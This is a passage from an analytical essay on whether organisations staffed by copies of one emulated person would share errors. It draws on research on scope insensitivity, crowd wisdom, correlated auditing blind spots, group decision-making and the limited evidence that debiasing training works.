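Both sides have had money at stake, so it is hard to take either count of passes and failures at face value. BP paid for the book that contains the 2017 review. Whitehead discloses that he worked for Florida on its case against BP, and Alaska used a study by Carson to assess the damage from the *Exxon Valdez*.

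A recent experiment in which no oil company was involved found moderate sensitivity to scope. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, showed 246 people, mostly students, nine minutes of the Amazon rainforest, either through a virtual reality headset or as an ordinary video. The presentation ended with a satellite view of two conservation programmes, one protecting 20 per cent of the forest and the other 50 per cent, and each person said what they would pay for each. The average amount was 67 per cent higher for the larger programme after the video and 77 per cent higher after virtual reality. Since the larger programme protected two and a half times the area, this is an elasticity of about 0.58. People who had to pay real money offered only about a fifth as much as the others, but they also offered more for the larger area.

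Every participant saw a film and both programmes, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show how many individuals respond to scale. The averages would be the same if everybody responded partially, or if about half raised their payment by a factor of two and a half and the rest didn't raise theirs.

### Dividing a fund

It is hard to say how much more people ought to pay to save more rainforest. The standard is clearer for lives, because most people would agree on reflection that saving a hundred times as many is a hundred times as good.

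Suppose some trustees have $10 million to divide between two programmes. With the whole fund, programme A would save 20 lives and programme B would save 2,000. Smaller grants would save proportionally fewer. The trustees divide the money in proportion to how valuable each programme feels to them.

| How much more valuable B feels than A | Grant to A | Grant to B | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times, as in the bird study | $4.8m | $5.2m | 1,057 |
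| 2.5 times (elasticity 0.2) | $2.8m | $7.2m | 1,436 |
| 14 times (elasticity 0.58) | $0.6m | $9.4m | 1,872 |
| No feelings, only calculation | $0 | $10m | 2,000 |

The second and third rows assume that the elasticity stays the same over a hundredfold difference, which none of these studies tested. Even so, the size of the bias matters. Trustees as insensitive to scope as the Atlanta shoppers would lose 943 lives, compared with 128 for trustees as insensitive as Chung's participants.

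The last row comes from a fixed value per life saved, which government agencies often use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If the trustees count each life as $5 million, every dollar spent on A brings $10 in benefits, and every dollar spent on B brings $1,000. B should therefore get all the money until it can't use any more. The trustees can work this out by multiplying, even if they don't feel a hundred times more strongly about B.

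The fixed value may be wrong. Agencies usually obtain it by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and Carson and colleagues admit that sensitivity to scale is a particular concern with such questions, because people find small risks hard to understand. Suppose people would pay $50 to reduce their risk by one in 100,000 and $60 to reduce it by one in 10,000. The first answer implies that a life is worth $5 million and the second implies $600,000. Such an error wouldn't affect the choice between A and B, since the same figure multiplies both, but it could matter a lot if the trustees were choosing between saving lives and building a park.

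### What changes if the trustees are copies

Each average in the bird study came from more than 280 different people, yet the averages were almost the same. The error is therefore mostly common bias, so a thousand strangers would divide the fund about as badly as a thousand copies of a typical person.

The earlier formulas for squared error show that using copies instead of strangers could make little difference here. B is worth 100 times as much as A, or two powers of ten. Suppose the typical person feels that B is worth only twice as much, or 0.3 of a power of ten, and that individuals vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.3. The common bias is then −1.7 and the variance of personal bias is 0.09. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error is about 2.89 for a thousand strangers and 2.98 for a thousand copies, an increase of only 3 per cent. The argument from lost diversity is therefore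 weaker here than for overconfidence or motivated reasoning.

It would be stronger if some people responded fully to scale and others ignored it, which is consistent with Chung's averages. Copies of someone who responded fully would then do better than a mixed crowd, and copies of someone who ignored scale would do worse.

Copies would also share their original's level of generosity. In the group that read about 2,000 birds, answers ranged from nothing to $1,550. Averaging the answers of a thousand strangers would even out these differences, but if the original would offer nothing, a thousand copies might all do the same.

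Assigning a fixed value to each life would help copies as much as it helps anyone else. The rule can be written down, any trustee can apply it, and an auditor can check the arithmetic. The operator could also show every copy both programmes side by side, since people respond more to scale when they can compare options.

### The few who count

A crowd of copies could still lack the minority who respond to scale and persuade others to do so. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration convened a panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to decide whether contingent valuation was reliable. According to Desvousges, the bird study figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a scope test in such surveys. The panel's six members may have felt no more for 200,000 birds than the shoppers did, but they knew that the answers should depend on the number of birds,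 and their 1993 report changed how economists designed their surveys.

Some economists would give such a minority even more power. Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic of contingent valuation, called it "hopeless" in 2012 and defended using experts to set economic values instead, according to the OECD.

Suppose 2 per cent of people would think of calculating when everyone around them was going by feeling. A group of a hundred strangers has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such person, who would lose a vote but might persuade the others, because the arithmetic is easy to explain. If the hundred are copies of one randomly chosen person, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any of them would think of calculating, but if one did, nearly all of them would.

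The size of this minority is unknown. A reader commenting on the online forum post *Scope insensitivity* points out that the research doesn't even establish how sensitive to scale committed altruists are, although they say they want to do as much good as possible.

Copies may not need someone among them who avoids a bias as well documented as scope insensitivity. If the original had learned to calculate, every copy would remember how, and if not, the copies could look it up. The lack of such a person would matter more for errors that nobody had yet noticed, because the copies would have no rule to look up.

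They might also refuse to use a rule that they understood. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a survey in Kenya in which people chose between saving one more child's life and giving cash to more families. About a quarter said that no number of extra families would make them choose the cash. This may be a sincere moral conviction rather than a mistake, and someone who holds it could still see that programme B saves more lives than programme A, but they could not use a fixed value to compare lives with money. About nine members of a board of twelve strangers from the same population would be willing to make that comparison, whereas on a board of twelve copies, probably all or none would.

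## What institutions gain and lose from having different people in them

The argument's third premise is that human institutions depend on different people's errors cancelling out. Some do, but this is only one of at least three ways institutions correct errors. Forecasting panels and markets combine many judgements into one. Audits, peer review and courts of appeal have one person check another's work. Records, checklists and repeated experiments rely on rules that should give the same result whoever follows them. Replacing different people with copies of one person would weaken some of these methods much more than others.

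### Combining judgements

The more a crowd outperforms its individual members, the more a panel loses by using copies of one person instead. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, asked nearly 2,000 people online up to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the dates of paintings to logic puzzles. On a single question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65 per cent of individual answers. Over all 20 questions on a topic, the crowd did better than about 85 per cent of people. It was more consistent than even the best individuals, who sometimes did badly on a question.

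On topics like these, an employer who copied someone from the top 15 per cent would lose little, provided the employer could identify those people in advance. On other tasks, a group may outperform even its best member. Bang and Frith describe studies of cancer diagnosis in which the majority opinion of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the best single dermatologist. Copies of that dermatologist could match the majority only if much of her error was random.

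A market needs disagreement to work. Most trades happen because the buyer thinks something is worth more than the seller does, or because one of them needs the money. Copies with the same information and the same needs would rarely trade with each other, and the price would reflect little more than one person's opinion.

### Checking someone else's work

Suppose three reviewers check a company's accounts in turn, and each misses 20 per cent of the errors. An error gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss errors independently, 0.8 per cent of errors get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

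Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one accountant who cannot detect 15 per cent of faults because of gaps in her knowledge, such as how to record a certain kind of lease. Each copy also misses about 6 per cent of the other faults through carelessness, for a total of 20 per cent. Three copies together catch nearly all the faults that one would miss through carelessness, but even a thousand copies would miss the whole 15 per cent.

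Strangers would not be fully independent either. Perhaps 5 per cent of faults are of a kind no accountant has yet thought of, so everybody misses them. If strangers miss the rest independently, three of them together let through about 5.4 per cent of all faults.

| Faults that get through | One reviewer | Two | Three | A thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent strangers | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0% |
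| Strangers who share a 5% blind spot | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Copies who share a 15% blind spot | 20% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 15% |

The copies let through nearly 19 times as many faults as fully independent reviewers, and about three times as many as the more realistic strangers. If the 15 per cent of faults that the copies miss includes the 5 per cent that nobody can see, replacing one of the three copies with a stranger reduces the share missed to 6.6 per cent.

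The example may overstate how well copies perform, because it leaves out who prepared the accounts. If another copy prepared them and corrected every fault it noticed, three quarters of the remaining faults would be ones that no copy can see. A copy reviewing the corrected accounts would find just under a quarter of the remaining faults, while a stranger would find about 63 per cent.

The copies would also make the accounts look cleaner than they are. An auditor can estimate how many faults remain from the overlap between two reviewers. If the second reviewer finds 80 per cent of the faults that the first one found, she has probably found about 80 per cent of all the faults. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, and two independent reviewers each find 800. About 640 will be found by both, so the auditor correctly estimates a total of 800 × 800 / 640, or 1,000. Two copies would also find 800 each,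 but about 753 would be found by both, and the auditor would estimate a total of 850. Since the copies would have found 847 between them, the auditor would think that only about three faults were left, when there were really 153.

### Rules that anyone can follow

Some checks, such as adding up a column of figures, depend much less on who does them. A surgeon who has to count the swabs before closing a wound will discover that one is missing, even if she is sure she never leaves any behind. If a checklist exposed half of the faults that the accountant can't see, her copies would let through 7.5 per cent instead of 15, which adding more copies could not achieve. The third premise is mostly false of institutions that rely on such checks.

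If the copies wrote their own checklist, they would probably leave out the faults they couldn't see. They could use the rules that human institutions have already written, but they might be slower to notice that they needed a new one. Repeating an experiment has a similar weakness. New data protect against a lucky result, but a copy might contaminate the samples in the same way as before or choose the same unsuitable statistical test.

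Rules also leave room for judgement. Jurors in criminal trials must give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, which should matter most when a jury is evenly split. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, re-examine MacCoun's 1990 experiment with four-person mock juries. All four evenly split juries acquitted an attractive defendant, but only three out of ten acquitted an unattractive one. The sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that people can apply the same rule more generously to some defendants than to others, and copies of one person would share whatever preferences cause this.

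### Groups that make a bias worse

A group of different people can be as biased as its members, or more so. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups, covering 15 biases. Discussion made some biases worse, reduced others and left others unchanged. Worsening was the most common result by a small margin. In one study, groups were more inclined than individuals to keep spending on a project because they had already spent a lot on it. In another, groups were slightly less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had seen it coming. Groups were generally more confident than individuals, but the evidence was mixed on whether this made them overconfident. Seven of the 15 biases had only one study each, so the count is weak evidence about groups in general.

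Kerr and colleagues explain the mixed results by how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision. Majority voting makes the most popular answer more common among groups than among individuals, whether it is right or wrong. If 70 per cent of people make a certain mistake, 84 per cent of groups of five strangers deciding by majority will make it. If only 30 per cent of people make the mistake, 16 per cent of groups will.

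The result is very different when a member who is right can prove it to the rest. A group of five then goes wrong only if every member does, which happens 17 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of people make the mistake. Kerr and colleagues report that groups tend to follow the majority on matters of opinion and the member with the right answer on problems such as simple mathematics. They add that what counts as proof depends on what the group will accept. Galileo could show his inquisitors that Jupiter had moons, but they were already certain that everything revolved around the Earth.

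If the mistake is a lasting feature of a person, five copies of that person will either all make it or all avoid it. If each group of copies were made from a different person, 70 per cent of the groups would then make the mistake, whatever method they used to decide.

| How the group decides | Five strangers go wrong | Five copies go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By majority | 84% | 70% |
| By accepting any right answer | 17% | 70% |

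When most people share a mistake and the group votes, copies of one person do better on average than strangers. They do much worse than strangers when a member who knows the right answer could prove it to the others. An institution therefore gains the most from having different people when its members must give reasons the others can check.

Members of a diverse group may never mention much of what they know. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which groups were less likely to discuss information known to only one member than information everyone had. A committee of specialists might therefore spend most of its time on the few facts they all already knew. But people can also learn from working together, and Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argue in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* that groups do well partly because their members become more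 accurate individually. Fresh copies of one person would have little to teach one another unless someone had given them different information.

### Seeing other people's answers

When people can see one another's opinions, those opinions tend to become more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this affects accuracy. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders had been registered in Switzerland in 2006 (there were 198). Each student gave five estimates per question. Between estimates, students saw nothing, the group's average or everybody's answers, depending on the question. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

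When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate became hardly any more accurate. The true figure also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, which made the range a less reliable guide.

The students' estimates became much less spread out and the error of their average did not rise, so by the diversity prediction theorem the typical student must have moved closer to the truth. But outsiders consulting the group were worse off, because they could no longer judge from its disagreement how unsure they should be. A panel of fresh copies would have this problem even before its members talked to each other.

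Later work suggests that the harm depends on who influences whom. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that groups in which everybody had equal influence became more accurate as they exchanged estimates, even though their opinions became more alike. Groups dominated by a few central people were more likely to become less accurate.

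Hearing each other's estimates can make a group's average more accurate if the people closer to the truth change their minds less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people say 90 and 150, which average 120. The first is fairly sure and stays at 90, while the second is less sure and moves halfway to the average, to 135. Their new average is 112.5, which is closer to the truth. Two copies who say 148 and 152 can't help each other much, because neither is noticeably closer to the truth than the other.

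According to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether social influence is good or bad depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. The kind of information people see matters too. In Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell when participants saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own. Accuracy hardly changed when they saw the three most recent answers or three answers from the most confident people.

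A committee of strangers can avoid much of the problem by having everybody write down an opinion before discussion. This helps copies much less, because their agreement comes mostly from their shared past.

### Treating like cases alike

Disagreement is sometimes the problem an institution is trying to solve. Two judges, for example, may give very different sentences to people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind "noise". Their definition is broader than the one used so far, because it also covers lasting differences between judges, which count here as personal bias.

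Suppose lasting differences between judges have a standard deviation of two years in prison, and day-to-day changes in each judge have a standard deviation of one year. If two different judges sentence identical defendants, the typical gap between the sentences is the square root of 2 × (4 + 1), or about 3.2 years. Two copies of the same judge would differ only in the day-to-day part, so the typical gap would be about 1.4 years. If the court starts a fresh copy from the same saved state for every case, identical cases should get identical sentences.

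Having different people as judges doesn't make individual sentences more accurate, because only one judge decides each case and no errors are averaged out. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the national statistics, but a robber who serves two years too many gets no benefit from another robber's serving two years too few. For a single decision, a copy of a randomly chosen judge is as accurate on average as any other randomly chosen judge, and the copies' decisions are more consistent with one another.

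The court might copy a judge who is two years too harsh. Every defendant would then serve two extra years, and if copies also heard the appeals, they would probably think the sentences were about right. Lawyers can usually spot a harsh judge by comparing sentences from different judges, but copies would show no such differences. Somebody would have to compare their sentences with an outside standard to find the error, but could then correct every sentence by subtracting two years.

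Copies would also find it easier to work together because they are so alike. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues describe a trade-off between skill and coordination. A group whose members each specialise in a different subject knows a lot, but its members have trouble understanding one another. If they all learn every subject, they understand one another but know little about any of them. Copies could avoid part of this trade-off, because a hundred of them could each learn a different speciality and still share a language, a sense of humour and decades of memories. However, they might still approach problems in the same way.

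A clan could also learn a lot about its own weaknesses. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about genetic clones, imagines older members passing on tricks for coping with the quirks they all share. Copies of the accountant could keep a list of their shared weaknesses, starting with leases. Each item would help every copy, but they could add a weakness only after somebody had noticed it.

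### One clan or many

The ruler Shulman describes would get very consistent officials by copying a few saved states. To make sure they could be trusted, Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. These methods might reveal a disloyal official, but they are less likely to reveal a loyal one who is wrong unless the test designers already know what mistake to look for.

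On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that firms and cities of emulations will avoid relying too heavily on any one clan of copies. He compares these clans to the family clans of farming societies, whose members lived and worked together for generations and had strong reasons to cooperate. Industry needed people to move house, change jobs and deal fairly with outsiders, so industrial societies gave up some of the benefits of family loyalty in exchange for flexibility. Copies would have even stronger reasons to favour one another, so Hanson thinks a firm dominated by one clan would suffer from nepotism and often have the wrong people in its jobs.

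*Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, adds an objection about innovation. If a ruler keeps one central emulation and makes only short-lived copies of it, there may be no easy way to combine what the copies learn from different tasks. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

These objections concern favouritism, skill and innovation rather than shared errors, although Hanson's earlier expectation that work teams will seek out diverse thinking styles comes closer. Even if a clan treated outsiders fairly, suited its jobs ideally and kept everything it learned, its reviewers would still miss 15 per cent of the faults in the accounts. But a firm that hired from several clans to prevent nepotism would also get people with different blind spots, which would give it some unplanned protection from shared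 errors.

That protection depends on where the firm puts each clan. In the same reply, Hanson expects that all the workers on some range of tasks will be copies of one intensively trained emulation. A firm could then employ fifty clans and still have a single clan prepare and check all its accounts. If it worried about nepotism, it would probably bring in another clan for the audit, because an auditor might go easy on copies of itself. It would have less reason to bring in another clan when nobody would gain from hiding a mistake, as when one engineer checks another's calculations for a bridge.

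## How well debiasing training works, and what copying changes

Hiring from a second clan protects a firm from its copies' blind spots without removing them. The firm might prefer to train the copies to make fewer mistakes. The argument's fourth premise is that this *debiasing training* reduces biases only slightly.

### The average trained student

The broadest evidence comes from schools and universities. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Their main estimate, from 41 of the studies, is that trained students did better than untrained ones by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.39).

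The statistic g is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores among individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trained student scores higher than about 60 per cent of untrained students, compared with 50 per cent if the training had no effect. The interval for g corresponds to a range of about 56 to 65 per cent.

Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in how researchers ran or reported it. They also saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. They left open whether students who improve on classroom tasks make better decisions elsewhere.

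In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press statement about the review, Swaryandini names overconfidence as relatively easy to shift. Confirmation bias was much harder, and two of the reviewers call it "almost impossible to budge" in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about their findings. Students could understand confirmation bias and still look for evidence that they were right. Practice with immediate feedback worked better than explanation, and games worked better than lectures.

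The encouraging evidence about overconfidence may not apply to excessive certainty, the kind that matters most here because it misleads an employer who consults many copies. The University's examples are people who think they are above-average drivers and people who expect a DIY job to take a weekend. Somebody could learn that she is an average driver and still be far too sure of her forecasts.

### An hour with a detective game

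An average over 41 studies includes some poor teaching, so the best methods might do much better. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two methods in *Debiasing Decisions*, funded by a US intelligence research agency. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a half-hour video about three biases, including confirmation bias, or spent about an hour playing a computer game in which they searched for a missing neighbour. After each level, players saw how biased their decisions had been and practised on more problems.

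Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterwards and eight weeks later. Players' confirmation bias was 1.09 standard deviations lower immediately after the game than before it, and 0.58 lower at eight weeks. Viewers' reductions were 0.38 and 0.26.

These figures look much better than 0.26 for the average trained student, but they compare people with their earlier selves. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the tests. The comparison between game and video is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. At eight weeks, the game's advantage was very roughly 0.3 standard deviations (0.58 for the game minus 0.26 for the video), close to the average effect in the meta-analysis. If the video had no effect, as happened in two experiments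 described in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), the random comparison supports an effect of only about 0.3 for the game.

The video taught people to recognise the three biases better than the game did, but people who played the game committed those biases less. On a 100-point recognition test, the video group improved from 35 to 69 and the game group from 36 to 59. An operator who tested copies only on what they knew about bias would have chosen the less effective training.

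### When nobody mentions bias

People who take a test right after a lesson about bias probably guess what the test is for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to avoid this by giving the same game to business students in Paris and testing them later in an ordinary class, without telling them the two were connected.

Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race. The exercise is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. It gives several reasons to race, but students who compare two graphs can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in cold weather. Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had already played the training game and 108 had not. Among the untrained students, 72.2 per cent made the worse choice and raced, compared with 58.8 per cent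 of the trained students. One version of the abstract gives the reduction as 29 per cent, but the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 per cent, which agrees with the two percentages.

Students had picked their own training sessions, so those who trained early may have been better at such problems anyway. They scored a little higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer, though the game could have caused that. The result held when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also held among the 50 students who had played within a day before or after the exercise, though that is a small sample.

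This is encouraging, but most of the trained students still chose to race, so a large group of them deciding by majority would have made the same mistake as an untrained group.

Few other experiments have tested people this way. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training, or that tested them in realistic conditions outside it. Only 12 met their standard. All 12 measured how long the effects lasted, and 11 used games or videos. Only one, probably the racing experiment, tested whether training carried over to a realistic setting. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that training would substantially improve people's decisions in real life.

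Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, ran an experiment at a conference attended by more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, and repeated it with master's students. They got usable answers from 56 analysts and 116 students. After a 15-minute lecture and a group discussion of the racing exercise, both groups showed less confirmation bias than before, but the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35 per cent of the questions, and the students to at least 45 per cent. Everyone received the training and took both tests in one session, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from practice rather than the lesson, or whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

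### A semester of practice

The most impressive long-term results come from a university course. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) tested 397 students in five introductory philosophy classes. Two of the classes, with 113 students in total, taught critical thinking, including five rules of good reasoning. One rule was to ignore *sunk costs*, meaning money, time or effort that you have spent and cannot get back.

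The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case in which most students applied it without help, then asked the class to commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester, students met cases in which the rule was less obvious. When students broke the rule, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

Bishop and colleagues measured the effect by showing students some facts and a badly supported conclusion. The students rated how much reason the facts gave for accepting the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). On sunk costs, the trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5.

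Sixteen months later, 28 trained and 66 untrained students answered new questions about the same rules. Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations for four of the five rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck will soon even out, perhaps because most students already avoided it. These effects combine the tests before the course, after it and 16 months later, so they do not show how much the training had faded. The gaps between the groups' average ratings are a better indication of that.

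| Rule | Gap at the end of the course | Gap 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation does not prove cause | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Ignore sunk costs | 3.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Consider what else you could do instead | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |

The remaining gaps are about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations, so much of the benefit evidently lasted. Some of the change may have occurred because the new questions were easier or harder than the old ones.

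A bigger problem is that students chose their own classes. Bishop and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain such large improvements, since both groups did about equally badly at the start. I agree that it probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, but people who sign up for critical thinking may also gain the most from it. The experiment had other weaknesses. Each test had only one question per rule, one of the researchers taught the course, the team had not registered its plan in advance, and only about a quarter of the students took the final test.

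### What the studies leave out

These studies cover the three biases very unevenly.

| Study | Nearest of the three biases | How people came to be trained | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | Motivated reasoning, through confirmation bias | At random, but nobody went untrained | 8 weeks |
| Sellier and colleagues | Motivated reasoning, through confirmation bias | By the date of the session they chose | About 7 weeks |
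| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | Motivated reasoning, through confirmation bias | Everybody was trained | Same session |
| Bishop and colleagues | None | By the class they chose | 16 months |

Confirmation bias overlaps with motivated reasoning, but someone can look only for supporting evidence without caring about the answer. The game teaches players to test, for example, whether honey made a cake turn out well, and few of them would be upset if it hadn't. None of the four experiments tested whether training helps people judge a claim they badly want to be true. The course on sunk costs might teach the biologist to abandon a procedure she knew was dangerous, even after ten years of work, but it might not stop her from believing the procedure was safe because she had spent ten years on it.

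There is more evidence on overconfidence than the table suggests, but little of it is about excessive certainty. Korteling and colleagues count only one experiment on overconfidence, compared with ten on confirmation bias, and they define overconfidence as overrating one's own ability. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues tried to reduce ten biases, including overconfidence, by teaching people to see the same mistake in different situations. They retested their 154 participants four weeks after the training. Bishop and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training sometimes fails and that its effects can be small and brief.

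*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* combines 46 articles about training people to judge their own knowledge. Its overall effect is 0.585 standard deviations, more than twice what Swaryandini and colleagues found. However, that estimate mixes several skills, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Even years of feedback may improve only the kind of judgement that the feedback covers. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain, were overconfident about general knowledge. Learning how confident to be about rain had apparently not taught them to doubt themselves in general.

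Korteling and colleagues' list does not include scope insensitivity. It does include one experiment on insensitivity to sample size, but that is the separate mistake of trusting small samples too much. The gap may not matter much in practice, since a trustee with a fixed value per life can multiply it by the number of lives without any training.

So the fourth premise is roughly right about ordinary classroom training. It is less certain for long courses with plenty of practice, and mostly a guess for motivated reasoning.

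### Training one copy

Copying reduces the time needed to train a workforce. If a course takes 150 hours, teaching it to 10,000 employees takes 1.5 million hours of their time. With an emulation, one copy can take the course, and the operator can then make 10,000 copies of the trained state, for an average of 54 seconds of training time per copy.

An employer could therefore afford training that nobody would give to ordinary staff, such as a year of individual coaching with feedback on every judgement. If that took 2,000 hours and the employer then made a million copies, it would work out to about seven seconds of training per copy. The game, the video and the risk analysts' session all took less than two hours, so we can infer little from them about how well a year of coaching would work.

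Copying can also prevent forgetting. The game's effect on confirmation bias fell by almost half in eight weeks. If the operator saves the emulation's state at the end of training and starts each day's copies from that state, no copy will be more than a day past its training.

The disadvantage of starting copies from a saved state is that they know nothing that has happened since it was saved. Copies from a state saved in March would need a briefing about April, and by the following March the briefing might take several hours. The operator could instead let one copy keep working, repeat its training every few months and save a new state each time. Repeating the training seems to help. In some of the experiments that Korteling and colleagues review, people who played a debiasing game twice showed less confirmation bias eight weeks later than people who played once.

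Restarting a copy does not help it apply its training to an unfamiliar problem, but an operator may not need it to. An ordinary manager has to both estimate costs and interview job applicants, so training that works on only one of these tasks is of limited use. An operator can train one copy to estimate costs and another to conduct interviews, save both states, and use each only for its own job. Each copy would be well calibrated about one thing, like the weather forecasters. This works for routine jobs, but it would not have helped the biologist, whose procedure was new.

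### One person's response

The effect of training may vary widely between people around the average of 0.26. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.4, which is an invented figure. About a quarter of people would then gain nothing or get worse. A firm with a thousand different employees would hardly notice, because its average improvement would still be close to 0.26. But a firm with a thousand copies of one person would get that person's result in every copy, even if the training had failed on her.

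Copies would also share any side effects of training. Bishop and colleagues found that trained students were somewhat more sceptical than the others, even of sound arguments. Sellier and colleagues found that training lowered students' confidence in their decisions by the equivalent of about four percentage points. That may have been an improvement, since students who choose to race when they shouldn't ought to be less confident. But if training made one emulation too hesitant, every copy would hesitate over the same decisions, with no bolder colleague to press them.

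An employer of copies can at least measure what training does to that person, much more reliably than any of the experiments described so far. The employer starts two groups of copies from the same saved state, trains one group and tests both. The untrained copies show how the person would have done without the lesson. The copies don't choose whether to be trained, none drop out before the final test, and the trained copies need no earlier test that would give them practice. The result might not apply to other people, but the employer only needs it to apply to these copies.

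The operator would have to measure the copies' improvement with the test, not by asking them how much they had improved. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no relationship between how biased the risk analysts and students thought they were and how much confirmation bias they showed. After the training, both groups still believed they were less biased than average.

This kind of experiment could measure motivated reasoning, which is difficult to do with people. Researchers could give two groups of the biologist's copies reports on her procedure that contain the same statistical mistake. In one report the mistake makes the procedure look safe, and in the other it makes it look dangerous. Suppose 40 per cent of copies find the mistake in the reassuring report and 70 per cent find it in the alarming one. Both groups have the same knowledge, earlier beliefs and skill, so the 30-point difference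 comes from how they treat the two conclusions.

It still would not separate the effect of her wishes from that of her earlier belief that the procedure was safe, but it would show whether training had worked. Good training would raise the 40 per cent towards 70. The operator would have to check both figures, because training could also close the gap by lowering the 70 to 40, leaving the copies as bad at finding welcome mistakes as unwelcome ones.

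### The best of a thousand methods

Shulman proposes going much further by testing teaching methods on huge numbers of copies. Experimenters would copy the best performers to create the next generation, delete the rest, and repeat. Shulman expects some of the methods to depend on the quirks of the person copied and others to work on unrelated emulations too. An employer whose emulations are all copies of one person would only need methods that work on that person.

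The copy with the best score may just have been lucky. If an operator tries 1,000 equally good methods, some will score above average because the test happened to contain questions that suited them. If this luck follows a bell curve, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, even though the method behind it is no better than the others. This gap grows with the number of methods tried, from about 1.5 standard deviations with ten methods to about 4.9 with a million.

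More realistically, some methods will be better than others. Suppose the test is out of 100, luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the methods' real effects have a standard deviation of 2.

| 1,000 methods | Winner's lead over the average on the test | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| All equally good | 16.2 points | 0 |
| Real differences, ordinary test | 17.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Real differences, 25 times as many questions | 7.2 points | 5.8 points |

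On the ordinary test, the winning method appears to lead by 17.5 points, but more than 15 of those points are luck. The longer test's winner has a smaller apparent lead but is a much better method, because luck averages out over more questions. The standard deviation due to luck falls from 5 points to 1.

To find out whether the winning method is really better, the operator must retest it on new questions, where its earlier luck will not help. Giving the ordinary test to more copies would not show this, because a method that happens to suit the questions will suit them for every copy that learned by it. Extra copies average out only their individual slips. If the operator retests the best 50 methods and picks a winner, that winner's score will again partly reflect luck, and the operator will need another set of new questions to measure how good it is.

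Retesting is especially important if the winners become the template for the next generation. Without it, the operator might breed copies for ten generations that are only good at the test, not less biased. A badly designed test can have the same result even if no copy wins by luck. For example, if an emulation is right 75 per cent of the time, a method could teach it to say it is 75 per cent sure of every answer. Its confidence would match its overall accuracy exactly, but would be useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The operator would also need to score the copies on how well their confidence distinguishes the two.

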